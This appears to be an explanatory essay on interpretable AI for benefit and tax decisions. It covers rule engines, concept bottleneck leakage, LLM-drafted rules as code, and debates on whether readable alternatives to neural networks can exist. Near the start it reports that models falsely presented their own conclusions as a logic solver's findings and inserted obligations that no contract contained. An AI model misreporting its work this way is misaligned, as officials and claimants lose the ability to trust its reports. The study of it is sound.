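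The rule engine did worse on yes-or-no questions that involved no arithmetic, such as whether somebody counts as a dependant. Gemini 3 Pro answered 92% of these correctly alone and 80% with the rules. The drop probably occurs because a model has to describe each case in the rules' fixed vocabulary and loses information in doing so.

The model may also appear to use the rules without doing so. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) had five models translate contract clauses into logic and report what a logic solver would conclude, then ran the solver to check. All five models sometimes presented conclusions as the solver's when the solver found that the clause settled nothing. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding invalid inputs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%. An authority can prevent this by running the solver itself and keeping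 the record.

Stopping a model from adding assumptions during translation is harder. Wang and colleagues found obligations in the translated logic that were not in the contract. In a benefit claim, a model might read "my daughter stays with me in the school week" and record that she lives with the applicant, which may be the point in dispute.

### Concept bottleneck models

In the first design people write the rules. A concept bottleneck model learns its second step from data as well. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it as two functions in a row:

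ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The network g turns the input x, such as a scanned letter, into predicted values ĉ for a list of concepts that people have named. The simple model f then predicts the outcome ŷ from those values alone. Training needs past cases in which people labelled both the concepts and the outcome. The system that identified birds from 112 characteristics worked similarly.

In principle, an official can read the concepts, correct a wrong one and see the new result. But each concept is usually a number between 0 and 1, and small differences in that number can carry information that the concept's name doesn't cover.

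Suppose an office pays a housing supplement and one concept is "pays rent". The simple model grants the supplement if

20 × (value for "pays rent") − 19

is above zero. Two tenants both pay rent. The network gives one a value of 0.99 and the other 0.91, because it has learned to give slightly lower values to letters from a district where officials used to refuse more claims. Both values mean "yes", but the scores are 0.8 and −0.8, so only the first tenant gets the supplement. If an official confirms that the second tenant pays rent and enters exactly 1, the score rises to 1 and the refusal becomes a grant. The official has only confirmed what the model already "knew".

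Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition of the kind in this example:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage occurs if the predicted concept Ĉ reveals more about the outcome Y than the true concept C does. As the paper's title suggests, some people defend leakage. It can raise accuracy when the list of concepts leaves out something relevant, but an authority would then be deciding on grounds it hasn't named.

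Leakage can occur even when a model's concepts are accurate, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out, and the two tenants show why. One warning sign is that a model predicts outcomes better than the true concepts would allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that this happens, and that correcting such a model's concepts by hand can make its predictions worse.

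*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in four designs, using one training run of each. Zero leakage means the predicted concepts carry no extra information.

| Design | Extra information about the outcome | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
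| Energy-based (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The last design looks best only because it predicts the outcome from the image rather than from its concepts. An authority that relied on these figures alone would buy the system whose stated concepts explain its decisions least.

A test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) is easier to interpret. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carried no information about their images, and retrained each model. A model that really decides through its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which is 10% accuracy with ten image categories. An existing design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly, while the paper's new design showed no sign of leakage.

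Another remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before the second step. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses "hard" models that do this. Both tenants would then get the supplement. The first design has the same protection if the network passes on only "pays rent: yes", because the rule base never receives the 0.91. Neither remedy helps if the network gets the concept wrong.

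### Rules that a language model drafts

In the third design, the network drafts the rules before anyone applies. If people have checked the rules, the reasons for every later decision can be traced as in any other rule-based system. How well this works depends on how good the drafts are and whether people can find the mistakes in them.

Early results were poor. The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, which Georgetown University's Beeck Center released in March 2025, describes experiments with SNAP and Medicaid rules in seven states. Researchers asked GPT-4o to fill in a template of eligibility rules. Without the policy documents, it got none of the income and asset limits right in any state, but it got all the citizenship and work requirements right, since these vary less. Supplying the documents helped. When the researchers asked for working code, detailed instructions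 gave the best results, but the code was still only partly correct. When they split the task into smaller steps, from summary to logic to code, the resulting program didn't run.

Models have since become much better at this. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, turned US tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of code:

1. A program extracts every box on a form and creates an empty function for it.
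2. A language model reads the official instructions and writes each function.
3. The researchers run the code on tax returns with known answers and compare every box.
4. The model rewrites the functions whose results differ, and the cycle repeats.
5. The researchers freeze the code and test it on returns that accountants wrote separately.

When GPT-6 calculated tax returns itself, it got 38% completely right, or 66% with web search. The code it wrote got 100% right after repair. Other models did less well. Claude Opus 5.5's code, for example, reached 85% by the same method. Forms are also easier than statutes, because the tax authority has already done much of the interpretation.

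The code passed every test but could still be wrong, because the test returns exercised only about 73% of its branches. Han and colleagues therefore picked 50 boxes at random and used another AI tool to compare Opus 5.5's function for each box with a human-written one. The tool searched for either a proof that the two functions always agreed or an input on which they differed. It proved 43 pairs equivalent. In six of the other seven, the model had made a mistake. In the last pair, the human-written function was wrong, giving some widowed taxpayers $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

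A mistake in drafting a rule harms everyone the rule covers, as in Colorado, while a misread payslip harms one family. GPT-5.5, an older model, wrote code for 2024 tax returns with an error in the line that calculates refunds. The error made every return with a refund wrong, and only 35% of returns came out right. But officials can find such a mistake by reading the rule, and one correction fixes it for everyone.

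Reviewers therefore have to actually read the rules. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model turns a plain-English request into a formal rule. The user sees the exact rule and decides whether to apply it, and a separate engine works out the consequences. This works better for a single amendment than for 10,000 lines of rules, which a tired reviewer may approve without reading. Placing each rule beside the article of law it implements, as Catala does, would help. So would checking results against records from outside the project, as *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) does, because a model that gets a statute wrong may repeat the error in the tests it writes.

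### Has the opacity only moved?

Critics can object that these designs hide the problem elsewhere. In the first two, a network that nobody can read still determines what the rules or the simple model receive, and a tidy list of reasons may make people trust the result too much. Wang and colleagues warn that formal output carries this risk. Checking the reasoning automatically may not help. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system that tests the reasons in California's food assistance notices against the written rules. Given the misread income of €1,620, such a system would find nothing wrong with the refusal.

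The objection is weaker when the network copies down something that people can check. The parent can compare €1,620 with the payslip without knowing anything about weights, and the office can measure the error rate by having staff read a random sample of files. Jurayj and colleagues add that, unlike a model's written reasoning, the engine's record is guaranteed to show how the facts led to the result.

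It has much more force when the "fact" is a judgement. Suppose a rule says: IF the applicant is fit for work, THEN refuse the benefit. If a network decides from medical letters who is fit for work, it has in effect decided who is refused, because the rule adds no further test. No single line in the file would prove the network wrong. People find such questions hard too. In Wang and colleagues' study, two trained annotators agreed only 81% of the time on whether a contract clause supported, contradicted or left open a given statement. An office that wants the benefits of the first design should therefore let the network read amounts, dates and names, and have an official decide whether somebody is fit for work.

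## Would a rule-based system as capable as a network be easier to understand?

Even if an office uses a neural network only to read amounts, dates and names, people still can't understand that part of its system. Some critics would replace it too, with a program that people can understand from end to end. The best known of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn describes the critics' complaint that training produces enormous tables of weights, or matrices, that nobody can understand, so developers should look for another way to build AI.

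Nobody has built a rule-based system that can do everything a modern language model does, so the two can't be compared directly. The dispute is about what such a system would have to contain.

### Do names make a model readable?

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth argues that a diagram of rain, sprinklers and wet sidewalks looks clear only because of its labels. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects his exercise and the temperature of his room, which both affect his sleep. He suggests that it may be lucky that networks have no labels, because nobody can then mistake a label for knowledge of what a part represents.

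Officials in a benefit office follow a procedure that connects the names in their rules with things in the world. The law defines "income", an official enters a figure under that definition, and the claimant can compare the figure with a payslip. No such procedure connects a network's hidden unit with anything outside the network. A name can still be wrong, as when Robodebt treated a yearly average as a person's fortnightly income, but people could discover that mistake from payslips because they knew what the number should have represented.

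How easy a model is to understand also depends on its size. The reader who proposed a milder title for Wentworth's essay imagines a task that a network can do with N unlabelled numbers and another kind of model can do with M. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the other model is obviously easier to understand. But nobody could understand either model if M were a trillion and N a quadrillion, even though the ratio is the same. XCON had only 6,200 rules, and even those became hard to change.

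Suppose programmers replaced an image classifier's 100 million weights with five million lines of ordinary code containing a million meaningless variable names. The code would be somewhat easier to study. But at ten seconds a line, one person would need almost seven working years to read it once.

*A new approach to interpretability*, a post from May 2026, answers Wentworth differently. It describes Sutra, a system for turning a symbolic program into a neural network and back. The post argues that accurate names matter less than a check showing that the program and the network behave the same way. It acknowledges that this argument goes beyond what the work has demonstrated. Even with a perfect check, people would still have to read the symbolic program, which could be five million lines long.

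### Does the difficulty come from the subject?

1a3orn thinks language models are hard to understand mainly because of what they have learned about, not because they are networks. People write about things that exist, might exist or could never exist, so a model that predicts their writing well has to represent a great deal about the world. 1a3orn therefore expects that any model as good as GPT-4 at predicting text would also be very hard to interpret at first.

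The essay also argues that there may be no better alternative. Intelligence evolved separately in several groups of animals, and all of them think with huge numbers of simple connected units. Programmers spent decades hand-building systems for vision, speech and translation, and networks overtook those systems within a few years. 1a3orn doesn't regard this as proof, but considers today's networks the easiest known connected systems to study. They calculate in regular steps, and anyone with the file can read every weight. Brain cells fire at irregular times, and measuring the strength of even one connection between them can take a lot of work.

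One way to test the claim about subject matter is to keep the task the same and change the network's structure. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* did roughly this by giving each neuron a few dozen connections instead of thousands. The resulting networks used far fewer parts for simple tasks, so structure accounts for at least some of the difficulty of understanding a network.

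The sparse models need so much more computing power that it is unclear how far this approach can go. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* expresses hope that better measures of interpretability could eventually lead to an interpretable GPT-1. OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018, and it was far less capable than the models an office would now use to read letters.

1a3orn compares critics of networks to an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's tables of observations and calls the movements of the stars inscrutable. Kepler later found simple laws in those tables. The comparison is encouraging for people who study networks, but AI developers, unlike astronomers, can choose how to build the system they want to understand. There may also be no equally short laws behind everything people write.

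### Who tells the program that tyres are black?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asks anyone who proposes a readable alternative to neural networks whether the source code itself states that tyres are usually black. He raises the question in the discussion of *Glass box learners want to be black box*, a 2025 essay by Cole Wyeth.

If the code mentions tyres, programmers must also write down that muddy tyres look brown, that some tyres are never black, and countless facts about other things. Cyc's builders tried something like this, and nobody could read the result from end to end. If the code doesn't mention tyres, it must contain a learning algorithm that discovers such facts. That algorithm could be short and clear, but so was the one that trained GPT-3. Byrnes concludes that developers end up with an unreadable mass of detail either way.

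The first of two main replies is that a learning algorithm could store what it learns in a form people can search. An entry might read "tyre: usually black, except when muddy", and an official could look it up even among a billion others. This would be progress over a network, where one fact may involve many neurons. But nobody has built such a system with the abilities of a current language model.

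The other reply is that only part of the system has to be readable. Some people would accept an AI system whose knowledge of the world nobody can read, provided they could read its goals. A public authority does something similar when it uses a network to extract the facts and written rules to decide. In both cases, good goals or rules can lead to a bad decision if the facts are wrong. For example, the parent whose gross pay the network recorded as net pay lost the benefit even though the rules were clear.

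### Can a clearly designed learner stay clear?

Wyeth imagines a short, elegant algorithm for intelligence, with comments that explain every step. He thinks a fairly short one is possible, but expects it to learn and modify itself until it looks like noise. He describes his argument as intuitive speculation with some mathematical support.

Part of that support concerns compression. The shortest possible description of something contains no pattern that could shorten it further, so it looks random. Wyeth suggests that a system that learns a great deal about the world is compressing it in this way.

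Shorter descriptions are sometimes easier to read, however. "€800 plus €300 for each person after the first" is shorter and clearer than a table of income limits for every household size. Wyeth's argument applies to systems that have removed nearly all repetition, and nobody knows how close a useful system has to come to that point.

Wyeth also cites Blum's speedup theorem, according to which some problems have a much faster program for every program that solves them. He takes this as a sign that better algorithms may keep getting more complicated. One reader replies that the faster programs in the proof rely on built-in tables of answers that no general procedure could calculate. If so, the theorem is weak evidence about software that people could write.

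Wyeth concludes that starting from a short algorithm may not help with safety if the result is unreadable anyway. Another reader replies that a well-understood design can still rule out particular failures. Fixing the signs of the benefit network's weights is a small example, because the guarantee it gives holds however often the office retrains the network.

### What Legg proved about powerful predictors

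Wyeth's strongest mathematical support comes from Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), which studies programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if its predictions are always right from some point on. The complexity of a sequence, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

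Legg proved that if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, then

K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that does not depend on n. In other words, a predictor that can learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity must be about that complex itself. The proof is short:

1. Take any predictor p and write a program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of its prediction.
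2. The predictor is wrong about every digit of the resulting sequence, so it never learns it.
3. The program consists of p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c.
4. If p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, this sequence must be more complex than n. So K(p) + c is greater than n.

For example, suppose a predictor starts by guessing 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The opposite sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a pattern a child would spot, but this predictor gets every digit wrong.

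The theorem supports the view that no short, elegant program can predict everything. But the theorem covers only predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, and Legg shows that a simple predictor can learn some very complex ones. For example, if a sequence starts with a million random digits and continues with zeros, a program that always predicts 0 will be right about every digit after the first million.

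He also shows that a single short predictor can learn every sequence that a program can produce reasonably quickly. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute, and benefit claims don't resemble them. But nobody could use the short predictor, because it tries all programs up to a certain length, which could take about 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the hundredth digit.

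A predictor can be complex in Legg's sense and still be easy to read. A telephone directory is long and no formula generates its numbers, yet anyone can look up an entry. A complex predictor might similarly be a very long list of clear facts, though it might also be so intertwined that it is hard to follow.

A second theorem is that mathematicians working in a given formal system cannot prove that any predictor above some level of complexity has this general ability to learn. Legg puts that level at around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text. The theorem doesn't prevent them from proving narrower properties, such as that the benefit office's network always accepts certain households.

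### Turning a network into rules

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, described how to convert a network into a decision tree that gives exactly the same outputs, which seems to settle the question in favour of rules. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) contains a formal proof that this is possible for ordinary layered networks with ReLU units. The tree's yes-or-no questions are about whether each unit is on, and each branch ends in a weighted sum of the inputs.

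The benefit office's network has two hidden units, and the conversion produces this tree, with amounts rounded to the nearest euro:

1. Is the income below €333 plus €417 per person? If not, unit A is off and the office refuses the benefit. If so, go to question 2.
2. Is the income above €778 plus €111 per person? If not, unit B is off, and the office grants the benefit if the income is below €278 plus €417 per person. If so, unit B is on, and the office grants the benefit if the income is below €455 plus €308 per person.

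Some combinations can't occur. A person living alone can't have both units on, for instance. After removing the unnecessary parts, we get two rules that make the same decisions as the network, apart from rounding:

- IF a household has one person, THEN its income limit is €694.
- IF a household has two or more people, THEN its income limit is €455 plus €308 per person.

These rules are much easier to understand than the nine numbers. A reader can see at once that people living alone have a separate limit, €69 lower than the formula for other households would give them, but can't tell from the rules whether anybody intended this.

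Aytekin similarly simplified the tree for a network with four hidden units, which he had trained to square numbers using examples between −2.5 and 2.5. The full tree had 16 endings, but only five remained once he removed those that no input could reach. The tree shows how the network will behave outside its training range. For any number above 1, the network multiplies by 3.47 and subtracts 2.83, so it would give the square of 5 as about 14.5 instead of 25.

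A network with n ReLU units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of units that are on and off, and an equivalent decision tree can need a separate leaf for each. A first layer of 64 units alone can have about 18 quintillion combinations, a number Aytekin calls "already intractable". Language models are harder still to convert, because their attention steps multiply activations by one another and so don't reduce to a weighted sum even when the units' states are known.

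*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that a network with only M neurons can represent a tree with 2ᴹ endings, because many paths through the tree share the same weights. Written out as rules, the tree needs a separate path for each ending. For a large network, the rules are therefore longer and harder to manage than the network itself, even though each path is a series of yes-or-no questions. With 30 inputs, a single question may also compare a weighted sum of all 30 with a threshold, which is not much like a legal rule.

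Real networks usually have far fewer combinations than 2ⁿ. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, found that the average number before training is at most about

(number of units)ᵈ / d!

where d is the number of inputs. This estimate doesn't depend on how many layers the units form. In experiments with images of handwritten digits, the researchers counted the combinations on two-dimensional slices through the possible inputs. The counts stayed close to the formula's value throughout training. It isn't a guarantee for every trained network, but it shows how much the number of inputs matters:

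| Network | Maximum, 2ⁿ | Typical number by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 300 units | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 45,000 |
| 5 inputs, 300 units | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 20 billion |
| 30 inputs, 128 units | 3 × 10³⁸ | 6 × 10³⁰ |

A computer could list all 45,000 combinations for a network that uses only income and household size, then merge them into a short table of limits. A network that scores tax returns on 30 figures has far too many combinations to list. So every ReLU network has a rule-based equivalent, but people can read it only if the network is small or has very few inputs.

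### The case for building a readable system from the start

People who want a readable system from the start often draw on experience with software security. Programmers usually make a complex program secure by restricting how they write it, so that certain faults can't occur, rather than by writing it in any way that works and inspecting it afterwards. For example, if a benefit program repeats a step once for each member of a household, anyone can see that it will eventually stop.

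Suppose an office finds a program whose author followed no such restriction. One part takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. It repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it produces 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture says that this works for every starting number, but mathematicians have not proved it despite decades of work. Someone can therefore read every line of a short unrestricted program and still not know whether it always stops. Restricting the input helps even here. People have checked every starting number up to 2⁷¹ by computer, so if the office accepts only smaller numbers, it knows that this part will stop.

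Critics of networks think training produces unrestricted programs. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce errors and places few limits on how the network arrives at its answers. Designers can add limits, such as fixing the signs of weights or allowing only a few connections per neuron. Catala's designers did the same for written rules by making the language report an error when two exceptions conflict. But each restriction prevents only the faults its designers had in mind, and nobody has found a set that makes a capable language model readable.

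A reader of 1a3orn's essay makes another argument. Researchers sometimes work out what a group of neurons does, such as detecting curves in an image. If they are right, a programmer can replace those neurons with ordinary code that does the same job, and the network will behave as before. Replacing every part this way would produce a readable program. Anyone who expects researchers to understand networks fully should therefore expect a readable equivalent to exist, and may reasonably wish that people had tried to build it directly.

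1a3orn replies that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it. A ReLU network has an equivalent decision tree, but for many tasks an algorithm that searches for trees directly might not find it in any practical amount of time.

Another reader responds with the example of chess, where programmers once hand-wrote what were essentially decision trees for judging positions. These worked reasonably well until neural networks replaced them. A tree-learning algorithm would probably never have found them, so people can sometimes design what an automatic search would miss. The reader still expects networks to produce results sooner wherever developers are free to use both.

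A program can give the same answers as a network without showing how the network works. A tree with quintillions of endings is one example. But an office that wants to replace a network may not need to know how it works. The network that adds numbers on a clock uses sines and cosines, whereas a programmer can get the same answers with one line of code that divides and keeps the remainder.

Some researchers now use trained networks to find readable programs. Neuroexplicit's *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a way to do this with transformers, the type of network behind language models. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. Programmers could already turn any RASP program into a transformer, but they had no way to turn a transformer into a RASP program. The new method rewrites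 a trained model's calculations in a more convenient form, finds the parts that matter and produces code.

It recovered simple programs from transformers that had learned to handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. In those cases, the critics were right that a readable equivalent existed, but researchers found it after first training a network. This doesn't show that a model that reads parole files also contains a simple program.

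### How much of this applies to a benefit claim?

Most of these arguments are about systems that contain a great deal of knowledge about the world. To calculate a benefit or a tax bill, a program needs only the law and the facts in the file, not general knowledge such as that tyres are black. For US tax forms, the code that GPT-6 wrote was more accurate than the model's own calculations. The code is also easier to check, because each function corresponds to a named box on an official form.

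Whether a small model can predict about as well as a network depends on the problem. One reply to Wentworth's essay says that a model can be much smaller than a network if people understand the process well enough to constrain the model tightly, or if the data are so noisy that a more complicated model could learn nothing more from them. Predictions of rearrest seem to fit the second case, since a weighted sum of just two facts did about as well as COMPAS. A small model loses much more accuracy when many measurements matter only in combination, as with the hand gestures.

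Reading letters, by contrast, takes broad knowledge of the world. Suppose a parent writes, "Their dad has had the kids since Easter, except when he's on nights." To work out who lives in the household, a reader has to know when Easter was, that "on nights" refers to shift work, and that the children probably stay with the writer during those shifts. A rule base that could interpret any such letter would need a large share of the knowledge in a language model, so 1a3orn and Byrnes are probably right that it would be just as hard to understand as a network.

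The office could avoid much of the problem by asking on a form how many nights a week the children sleep at the parent's home. A simple program can use the answer, and the parent can check it. But a parent whose arrangements change from week to week may have no correct number to enter, so the office would still need someone to read the parent's explanation.

Some laws also require a judgement, for example about whether repaying a debt would cause undue hardship. To match an experienced caseworker's judgement, a rule base would have to cover illness, debts, family breakdown and many other circumstances, and could easily become unreadable. Legislators can keep the rules readable by replacing the judgement with a fixed threshold, but that changes the policy. The Dutch childcare rule was simple enough for anyone to apply, but it led to ruinous repayment demands.
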